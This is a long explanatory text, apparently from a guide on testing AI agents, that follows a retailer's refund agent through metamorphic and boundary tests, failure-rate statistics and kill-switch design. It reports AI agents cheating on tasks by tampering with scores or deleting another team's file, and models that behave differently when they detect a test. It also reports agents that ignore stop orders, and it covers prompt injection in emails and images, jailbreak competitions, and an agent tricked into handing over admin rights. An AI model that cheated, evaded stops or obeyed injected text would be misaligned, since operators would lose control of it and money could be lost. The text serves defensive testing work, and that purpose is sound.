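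The program leaves numbers alone so that an error can't change the answer to a problem. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a refund agent depends heavily on order numbers, dates and prices, so the retailer should add its own test in which a customer swaps two digits of an order number. The right response to this test is different from the original one. If the mistyped number belongs to somebody else's order, the agent should ask the customer to check it, without revealing whose order it is.

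Disturbance tests cover only the kinds of damage their designers thought to include, and training on those kinds doesn't solve the problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention earlier work in which a model trained on one type of blur remained weak against other types, and they discourage developers from training on the test disturbances.

### Boundary and random inputs

A *boundary test* uses values at and on either side of a limit where the right answer changes. The tester can choose these values from the rules, without using the model. For a 30-day refund period, the tester would submit claims made 29, 30 and 31 days after purchase. If a clerk must approve every refund over $200, the tester would request refunds of $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01. Ordinary code can check the results against the written policy, so these tests are easy to run after every change.

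These inputs also expose gaps in the retailer's policy. When a customer writes from Los Angeles at 11 p.m. on day 30, it is already day 31 in New York, and the retailer has to decide which date counts. A customer who claims $150 for each of two items, in separate emails, stays under the limit both times but receives $300 in total. If the policy doesn't cover such cases, the agent has no right answer to give.

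A learned model may also have limits that nobody wrote down. Suppose the agent approves a claim for $80 and refuses the same claim at $400, though the policy treats them alike. The tester can try $240, the midpoint, and keep halving the gap between approved and refused amounts. Seven trials narrow the turning point to within $2.50, and the tester can then look for the cause. The search works only if the agent answers consistently, so each trial may need several repeats. It can also miss a second turning point elsewhere in the range.

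Random inputs take less thought to write. A program can send the agent empty emails, strings of meaningless characters or an enormous attachment, and check for obvious faults such as a crash or a payment without an order. Because nearly all random text is nonsense, this tests the surrounding software more than the agent's handling of claims. It is more useful to assemble plausible claims from randomly chosen parts, such as a language, a product, a delivery date and a reason.

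Random testing is a poor way to find rare faults. If one combination in a million triggers a failure, 10,000 random claims have about a 1% chance of including it. Testers can do better by choosing claims so that every pair of values from different attributes appears together at least once. For ten attributes with five values each, a few dozen claims are enough. These would catch an agent that mishandles glassware claims in Polish, but could easily miss one that does so only when the parcel is also late.

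### Tests that don't need the right answer

*Metamorphic testing* avoids the oracle problem by comparing two outputs with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the outputs have the expected relationship, called a *metamorphic relation*. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and illustrates it with arithmetic. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that gives different squares for 12 and −12 has a fault, and the tester can report it without knowing what 12 squared is.

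In the most common kind of relation, the change shouldn't matter and the output should stay the same. The retailer could start with these two tests:

| | First claim | Second claim | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | A calm email about a vase that arrived broken | An angry email with exactly the same facts | The decision and the amount |
| Format | A purchase record pasted into the email | The same record attached as a spreadsheet | The decision and the amount |

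The tester has to reset the order database between the two claims. Otherwise the agent could correctly refuse the second one as a duplicate.

Input format is worth testing because it can change a system's decision. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four document-handling systems the same content in four file formats, in 48,000 runs. On average, the decision differed between formats in 41% of cases. One system was asked which of two patients needed care more urgently. It correctly found no medical reason to prefer either when the record was a plain text file, but cited the patients' jobs and put one first when the same record was a table.

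Some of that 41% may be ordinary variation, because repeated runs also produced inconsistent decisions. The retailer can measure this by sending the unchanged claim several times as a control. If the agent's decisions vary nearly as often on the unchanged claim as they do across formats, the file type isn't the main problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering documents by format, without retraining any model, could remove up to 44% of the inconsistent decisions.

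The tone test is harder to judge, because a rewritten message may carry new information. An angry customer who writes that the vase is "in a thousand pieces" has also described the damage. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by asking physicians. They rewrote patients' messages in a more colourful or more uncertain tone, or changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. They then had both models and physicians decide whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

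On the original messages, the older model GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its agreement fell by about ten percentage points when the tone became more colourful. Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same after rewriting. Across all four kinds of change, agreement still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for another model, Qwen2.5-32B. This selection favours the physicians, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between them and the models, but it does show that the models changed their advice when experts saw no reason to. The retailer could have two or three clerks judge a sample of its rewritten claims to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the right decision.

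Other relations require the output to change, or allow it to change in only one direction. For example, if the agent refuses a claim made ten days after purchase, it shouldn't approve the same claim made 40 days after purchase.

The method's main advantage is that one relation can produce a test from every email in the archive. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three language models in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of the tests on average, though the rate varied from zero to 80% depending on the relation.

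Many of these were false alarms. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the rest, for example, the change had altered the meaning or both answers were acceptable. If the same share held for all the violations, the real rate would be closer to 11% than 18%. All three models are now old, so neither figure is a good guide to current ones. False alarms will probably persist with newer models because they come mainly from the ambiguity of language.

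Metamorphic tests can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. One that refused every claim would pass both the tone and format tests, so the retailer still needs some claims whose answers clerks have agreed on. Cho and colleagues found that the two approaches catch partly different faults. Terragni suggests that a team start with five to ten relations specific to its system and rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change.

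### Simulated roads

How a car drives affects what it encounters next, so a set of separate photographs can't test its driving. In a simulation, the driving software receives artificial camera and sensor data and sends back steering and braking commands. The simulator moves the virtual car accordingly, then produces the next set of data. Engineers can stage a child running into the road thousands of times without endangering anyone.

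The tester writes a scenario with adjustable values. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out ahead. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. On a wet road, where braking might be only 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 31. The car would therefore stop in time for a pedestrian 30 metres away on a dry road but not on a wet one. It makes sense to concentrate tests around these stopping distances, because they reveal more than thousands of scenarios in which the pedestrian is 100 metres away.

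A simulator can easily detect some failures, such as a collision. Detecting others requires a limit that engineers set beforehand, such as the smallest acceptable gap between a car and a pedestrian, or the greatest speed allowed for a warehouse robot near a person. Metamorphic relations are also useful here, since nobody can specify the one correct path through a busy junction. For instance, adding fog shouldn't make the car drive faster. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes a tool that derives such relations from driving rules, makes new tests from existing ones, runs them and reports violations.

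Simulations miss whatever their designers left out. Real pedestrians, for example, do stranger things than the rules written for simulated ones allow. Artificial images may also differ from real ones in ways people don't notice, and Saxena and colleagues' results with mild blur suggest that such differences could affect a model. A simulation can also cover too little of the system. Simulating one Waymo car at one dark junction would have missed the backlog of confirmation requests in the San Francisco power cut, because finding it required simulating both the fleet and the people answering its requests.

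### Simulated workplaces

An agent needs a simulated workplace for much the same reason. The retailer can reuse the invented customers and dummy payment system from its red-team exercise. The tester gives the agent a normal day's work and puts a difficulty somewhere in it.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection by putting hostile text in the material that an agent reads. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, such attacks work because language models often have trouble distinguishing their instructions from the data they are working on.

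The tester should try every way text can reach the agent, including attachments, delivery notes and photographs. In one of Microsoft's exercises, a model usually refused harmful requests that testers typed, but often complied when they put the same kind of request in an image. A retailer that tested only the body of the email would miss a weakness like that.

The tester detects a failure by comparing the simulated records before and after the run. The agent's closing message isn't reliable evidence, since it could contain a refusal even though the money has gone. Running the same case without the hostile text also helps. Both runs should end with the same payments, which makes this another metamorphic test. The tester should also check that the honest customers in the batch still got their refunds.

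An invented workplace is usually tidier than a real one. Its payment system probably responds at once, and its customers don't send several emails about the same parcel. The retailer can make it more realistic by adding faults, such as a payment that goes through but returns an error message. The agent passes if it checks the records before retrying the payment.

### Letting one model write the tests and another grade them

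Writing thousands of test cases by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use language models to generate them. One model generates test cases from a description of the system and the harms to look for. Testing software runs them on the system, and a second model grades the results against written criteria. The first model can then write variations on the cases that came closest to causing harm. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool, to help automate its exercises after it had too many products to test entirely by hand.

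Models can also do some of the harder preparation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and found researchers using language models to propose metamorphic relations from requirements, documentation and source code, and to write the programs that check them. For the retailer, a model could read the refund policy and suggest relations that no clerk had thought of. It could also write the same complaint in 20 languages, though native speakers should check some of the versions.

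A large number of tests can give a false impression of coverage. A model asked for 1,000 dishonest claims may write 1,000 versions of the same few lies. The retailer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how many claims it needs for each product, language and type of fraud, and by adding real cases from its clerks.

Generated tests can also be hard to repeat. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes a system in which models write tests for the interfaces that programs use to communicate. The same test idea sometimes became different code in different sessions, even with settings meant to minimise randomness, and some ideas never became working tests. Variation between sessions can uncover extra faults, but it makes it difficult to compare two versions of a product. The retailer should save the generated claims and run the same set on both versions of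 its agent, then run any new claims as a separate batch.

Grading is the weaker half of the process. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated scores above a threshold as agreement. To reduce false alarms, they set the thresholds to catch only 75% of the real faults in a trial sample. Similarity scores are also unreliable for checking refunds, because "we have sent you $20" and "we have sent you $200" are nearly the same sentence. Ordinary code can compare the amounts exactly, so the retailer needs a model only for questions such as whether a reply was misleading.

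A grader that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test claims expose a real failure. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 real failures and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The grader still saves a lot of work. At two minutes per claim, a clerk could check the 585 flagged claims in about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole batch. But the clerk would not see the ten failures that the grader missed, which are among the more than 9,400 claims it passed.

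Rereading a few hundred of those passes would probably turn up none of the ten. The retailer will learn more by planting 50 failures that clerks have already confirmed and counting how many the grader catches. Some of these failures should contain hostile instructions, because the grader reads the same text as the agent and the same trick may work on both.

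## What test results say about failures after release

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 test claims through its refund agent, and clerks check every result and find no failures. The agent may still fail after release, because it will handle more than three times as many claims on its first day. The retailer can rely on the clean result more if it ran many tests, if the tests closely resemble real claims, and if no one is trying to make the agent fail.

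### What a clean test proves

If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of handling one case correctly, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of handling *n* independent cases correctly. At a failure rate of 1%, 3,000 correct results in a row would be practically impossible. At 0.01%, they would happen about 74% of the time, so the test can't rule that rate out. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

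(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 clean claims, the bound is 0.1%, or ten failures a day at 10,000 claims a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

The retailer would need 30,000 clean claims to lower the bound to one failure a day, and 900,000 to lower it to one a month. A single failure among the 3,000 claims would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 16 failures a day. If engineers then repair the fault, they can't count the other 2,999 claims as clean, because the repair may have changed how the agent handles them. They have to restart the test, preferably with new claims.

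The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and that somebody notices every failure. If the retailer made its 3,000 claims by writing 30 versions of each of 100 emails, and the agent treats all versions of an email alike, the retailer has tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3%. If an automated grader replaces the clerks and misses half the failures, the bound for 3,000 independent claims doubles to 0.2%.

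Most importantly, the test claims have to resemble real ones. If 2% of customers send a photograph of a handwritten receipt and the test includes no such photographs, the agent could get a perfect score and still mishandle all 200 of those claims a day. Testing on a random sample of recent claims would reduce this problem, though even a good sample could go out of date if, for example, a postal strike changed the kinds of claims coming in.

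Stress tests deliberately include a larger share of difficult cases than normal use does, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the normal one until someone adjusts it. If the agent fails on 4% of difficult claims, and 5% of real claims are difficult, these claims add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 20 failures a day. The retailer can make this adjustment only if it knows how common difficult claims are. Some recent models can also detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently in real work, which makes test results a less reliable guide to failures after release.

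### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

Recording only a pass or a fail discards useful information. An agent that pays out on a fraudulent email once in 100 tries is closer to failing than one that never does, but a single try would usually give the same result for both. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to forecast failures that a small test would miss. Their method has three steps:

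1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful output, either by running the query many times or by reading the probability from the model.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line showing how the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in use.

The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Each tenfold increase in queries brings the logarithm of the highest probability closer to zero by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 emails wins an undeserved refund with probability 10⁻³ (0.1%), and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻² (1%). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If the pattern continues, it will be −1.33 (a probability of about 5%) for the worst of 10,000 emails, which is one day's claims, and −0.89 (about 13%) for the worst of 100,000.

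Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour.

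A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since with a forecast of 5% for the worst email, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

Later work shows how much depends on the first assumption. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on toxic prompts from real chat logs to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

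A small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is that dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in real use will include about a hundred. If results on ordinary prompts don't indicate how the model will handle those hundred, no method of extrapolating from the test will help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a password-guarding game and a simple simulated world with traps, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. A retailer that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do this retraining.

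*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. However, the set consisted of 309 requests, each paraphrased 25 times, and the researchers split it at random. Nearly every request must therefore have appeared in both parts, so the experiment didn't test whether the forecasts hold when users ask for something new.

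Another approach is to search for rare failures and estimate how often they would occur in normal use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this in 12 models for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. The retailer has less reason to worry, because its test payment system moves no money.

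### Attackers who keep trying

The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to attackers, who deliberately choose inputs that are likely to make the system fail. If one possible email in a million fools the refund agent, honest customers will hardly ever send it, but a fraudster who discovers it can send it every day.

Even an unreliable attack usually works if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

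1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A fraudster with 50 accounts who makes five attempts from each has a 92% chance. Improving the model so that each attempt succeeds only 0.1% of the time would reduce the fraudster's chance to 22%, but it would rise to 63% over 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts rarely all have the same chance of success. Attackers learn from refusals, so their chances may improve. A 1% average could also mean either that every fraudulent email has a 1% chance of working or that one email in 100 always works and the others never do. If an attacker picks one email at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. A tester therefore has to vary the emails as well as repeat them.

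Persistent attackers can get AI agents to break their policies, as a public competition showed in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, invited people to attack agents built on 22 language models, in 44 simulated workplaces with tools and written policies. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its policy more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it, which is a concern for agents that read customers' emails and attachments.

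The researchers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. One attempt per target caused 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts caused close to 100% on most models. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break.

Those models are old now, but attackers still succeed against newer ones. In a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. By the formula, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts with a 0.3% success rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Skill also matters, because only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded.

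### What a failure rate counts

The 2025 competition yields very different failure rates depending on what counts as a case:

| What counts as a case | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | About 3.4% |
| One session, which can include several attempts | 12.7% |
| One kind of violation, if any attempt on a model succeeds | 100% |

All of these figures are correct. The rate per attempt helps a retailer decide how many tries to allow before blocking an account. The last figure is more relevant if a single success would be a disaster.

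Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts leads to mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's attack generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while the rival generated only one. Over 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. In their own experiment on an older model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests 50 times each with no special technique, and 83% succeeded at least once.

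The criterion for failure can change a rate just as much. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three. In another competition, Gray Swan required attacks to work in every test case, and about 7% of submissions passed. Some published criteria are also questionable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" requests about political activities from one study and found that answering them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. The study would have counted answers to the other nine as failures, even though a model that gave them might be safe.

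An imperfect grader distorts the rate further:

reported rate = share of failures caught × true rate + share of successes wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. A grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured failure rate averages 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The researchers recommend measuring a grader's errors separately for every system it grades.

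The retailer can use those measurements to correct the failure rate. The grader flagged 585 of 10,000 claims when only 100 had failed, which gives a rate of 5.85%, but solving the formula for the true rate brings it back to 1%. When failures are rare, though, a small measurement error can make the corrected rate far too high or too low. If the grader wrongly flags 5.5% of good results instead of the 5% that the retailer measured, the corrected rate will be more than half a percentage point too high. It is safer to have clerks check all the flagged claims.

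### Comparing how often models cheat

Studies of cheating by AI agents show all these problems. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits had found far less, including 0.3% from NIST, but NIST's figure was a share of all logs, not of passes. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of tasks, and 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. Different models and a more thorough search may explain much of the remaining gap. NIST describes its figures as the detections of its current tool, which could miss cases.

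A buyer learns even less about how often models cheat from a headline that they all do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating. With enough runs, testers will catch nearly every model cheating at least once. A model that cheats in 1% of runs, for example, has about a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs.

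Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, allows a fairer comparison because all 20 models in its cheating test face the same 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if, for instance, it tampers with its score or reaches its goal by crossing a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Each score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated:

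| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain because each variant of a scenario gets only five runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score is also uncertain, so the table alone doesn't show which of the two cheats less.

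An average score also doesn't show which scenarios a model cheats in. A model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. If the one bad scenario resembled refund work, the retailer should avoid that model despite its good score. Gray Swan publishes results for each type of environment, so a buyer can check for this.

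A model that rarely cheats doesn't necessarily resist attackers either. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions, although several models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated less. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it also sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

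The tracker can help a retailer shorten its list of models, but it can't replace tests of the retailer's own agent. Comparing scores from different competitions is even riskier. Attackers succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 competition and 2.8% in the November 2026 one, but the tasks and participants were different and attackers had gained 20 months of experience, so the small drop doesn't mean that models barely improved.

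### Limits around the model

If determined attackers can break every model, it may be better to restrict what a broken model can do. Raff and colleagues made this argument in 2023, mostly about models that classify images, files or transactions. They advise most companies to look at the whole system before hardening the model against attack. Besides reducing accuracy, hardening can by their estimate multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000. They suggest several measures that leave the model alone:

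- Make it harder to use the system, for instance by requiring a payment card.
- Add fixed rules that an attacker can't bypass by fooling the model.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack has less time to pay off.
- Have people check a random sample of decisions to see how common attacks are.

The 3/*n* bound is useful for the last of these. If clerks check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all decisions, assuming the clerks can recognise them.

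Raff and colleagues support the argument with eight cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and fraudulently obtain $77 million. They think registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have offered better protection than relying on faces. For the antivirus program Cylance, by contrast, a hardened model was one of the few workable defences, because the company couldn't control how people used its product at home. Researchers could study the program on their own computers and learn which pieces of text made it treat a malicious file as safe.

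Suppose a model decides refund claims sent by email, but the payment system pays only once per order, never more than the purchase price, and never more than $200 without a clerk's approval. A fraudster with 50 accounts and one genuine order on each can then get at most $10,000 without convincing a clerk, even if every email fools the model. The fraudster also has to pay for the 50 orders first. Making the model ten times harder to fool would lower the chance of each fraudulent refund but wouldn't set a maximum loss. Engineers can also test the $200 rule at its boundary and read the code that enforces it, which gives them more confidence in the rule than thousands of test claims without a failure could give them in the model.

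Recent experiments with agents offer some support. Kouremetis told models not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and found that a fixed rule on their use of tools reduced successful cheats by about 79%. The rest still got through, so the details of a rule matter. Dang works for a security company, and one experiment can't show how well other rules would work.

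Raff and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this argument. They advise banks and other institutions where attackers could gain large rewards to consider hardened models. This advice may also apply to a refund agent, since it pays out money. The break-even point also depends on the cost of fraud. For the photograph checker, the share of attacks that would justify hardening falls from 9% to about 1% if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error. Limiting refunds makes each attack less costly, so the retailer should set its limits first and then work out whether hardening is still worthwhile.

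Their assumption that attacks are rare holds up less well today. It rested partly on how hard it is to attack a classifier without inside knowledge, but anyone can put instructions to a language model in an email. More frequent attacks strengthen the case for hardening the model, if hardening works. The competitions suggest that it works only partly for language models, so limits around them are probably more valuable now than in 2023.

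Limits do little against a customer who lies about a broken $40 vase, because the claim breaks no rule. They also don't help an honest customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses, who has to depend on the model's accuracy and on being able to reach a clerk who can overturn its decision.

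## How a kill switch is built

A $200 limit on the refund agent caps the cost of each mistake, but the agent will keep repeating the mistake until something stops it. Factory engineers were stopping dangerous machines long before anyone had to stop an AI agent, and most of their rules also apply to software.

### Emergency stops on machines

The large red button on a factory machine starts its *emergency stop function*. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action start this function and that it override everything else the machine is doing. A single action matters because someone whose colleague has a sleeve caught in a press has no time to log in and choose from a menu. The function must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

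Under the same standard, the designer must work out the effects of a stop beforehand so that the person at the button doesn't have to. The stop must add no new hazard and need no further action. Sometimes part of the machine has to stay on. A magnetic chuck, for example, grips a piece of metal with a magnet and could let it fly if the stop cut its power. After a stop, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start it.

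A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, defines them by what happens to the power, and each has a rough equivalent for the refund agent:

| Category | The machine | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Loses access to payments immediately, even halfway through one |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | Finishes or reverses the current payment, then loses access |
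| 2 | Comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power | Pauses and keeps its access |

According to *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only to change the operating mode. This is probably because a machine with its power on can move again if the controls fail. Similarly, the retailer could leave the agent's access in place when pausing it to update the refund policy, but not when an attacker may be steering it.

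Some machines stop faster with the power on. A heavy rotor may coast for minutes without power, while a powered motor can brake it. If the agent loses access halfway through a payment, the retailer may not know whether the money went out. A controlled stop avoids this, but it needs a deadline, such as 30 seconds, after which access ends whether or not the payment has finished.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so the retailer should keep its $200 rule however good its kill switch is.

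### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how three older technologies stop. On an escalator, the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. Even so, engineers provide two kinds of stop. A "glide stop", used for ordinary halts, brings the stairs to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency stop acts immediately and can make people fall.

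A chemical plant needs a more elaborate procedure. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt may cause the leak or explosion that the operators wanted to avoid. Engineers therefore fix the order of shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection, including relief valves and alarms that operators respond to. In one automatic layer, controllers operate valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. In most plants, a loss of power or signal has the same result.

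Stopping a train means considering the other trains on the line. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the rear guard of a train stopped on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one first, and put small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go on cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

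The refund agent shares a feature with each of these older machines. Any clerk may notice that it has gone wrong, it may be partway through making payments, and other systems, such as the warehouse expecting the returned goods, depend on it. Perez argues that agents are harder to stop than the older machines, partly because a capable agent may act to avoid the stop and partly because several companies control the parts. The retailer runs the agent's program, perhaps on a cloud provider's server, while a developer runs the language model and a bank moves the money.

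### From the command to the safe state

Either a person or software can trigger a kill switch. If a retailer's AI agent pays refunds on orders that don't exist, a clerk who notices might press the stop button on the operator's screen. TechTarget's overview of kill switches for agents recommends *circuit breakers*, which halt an agent automatically when a measurement passes a limit. The retailer might set one to stop the agent if refunds exceed $20,000 in an hour.

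The switch then has to check who sent the stop order. Perez recommends verifying both the sender's identity and their right to order that particular stop, because an attacker can hijack a system that accepts orders from anyone who seems plausible. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and an agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. An email ordering the refund agent to stop should therefore have no effect, even if it appears to come from head office. The clerk's button is on a separate screen that already requires a login, so the check takes no extra time.

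Attackers can also target the switch itself. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A kill switch shouldn't rely on the language model to carry out the stop order. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether running agents halt when told to. The agents were checking the health of a server, and the order arrived after their first or second command. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, didn't stop in any of 40 trials. When the order appeared in the output of a command, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

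Those models are old, and newer ones may follow stop orders more reliably, but a stop that works 80% of the time isn't good enough for a payment system. In a further test, Munirathinam had the surrounding program end the run as soon as the stop order appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% of trials when the same task relied on the models to stop themselves.

A kill switch can work because a model's output has no effect until other software acts on it. A retailer, for example, can put a small program, or *gate*, between its AI agent and the payment system. Before each payment, the gate checks whether a stop is in force. If so, it blocks the payment, whatever the model has produced.

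The gate also has to deal with work in progress. What it should do depends on how far each refund has got:

- If the agent has decided on a refund but not sent it, the gate blocks the payment and returns the claim to the queue.
- If the bank has confirmed the payment, the gate can only record it, because the money has gone.
- If the gate has sent the payment and received no reply, it asks the bank what happened before trying again.

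Common software for building agents handles such cases badly. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks. Five can pause an agent for human approval, but in all five the pause held back one action while another in the same step went ahead. If the refund agent requested approval for a $400 refund and wrote to the customer about it in the same step, the customer could hear about the refund before the clerk refused it. Khan also found that some frameworks repeated completed actions when a run resumed, and that in some an action took effect after the run had supposedly ended.

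How much this matters depends on the task. In Khan's live tests, actions escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs, but in more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. The gate holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, cancels rejected actions and refuses duplicates. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. But it works only if every action has to pass through it, so the refund agent must have no other route to the payment system.

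Finally, the clerk needs to know that the stop has worked. Perez describes an incident at London's Holland Park station in 2013, when passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track. A notice that the command was sent doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so it is better to check the payment system itself. The switch can attempt a one-cent test payment with the agent's credentials, confirm that it was refused, and show the clerk that the payment records contain nothing new from the agent.

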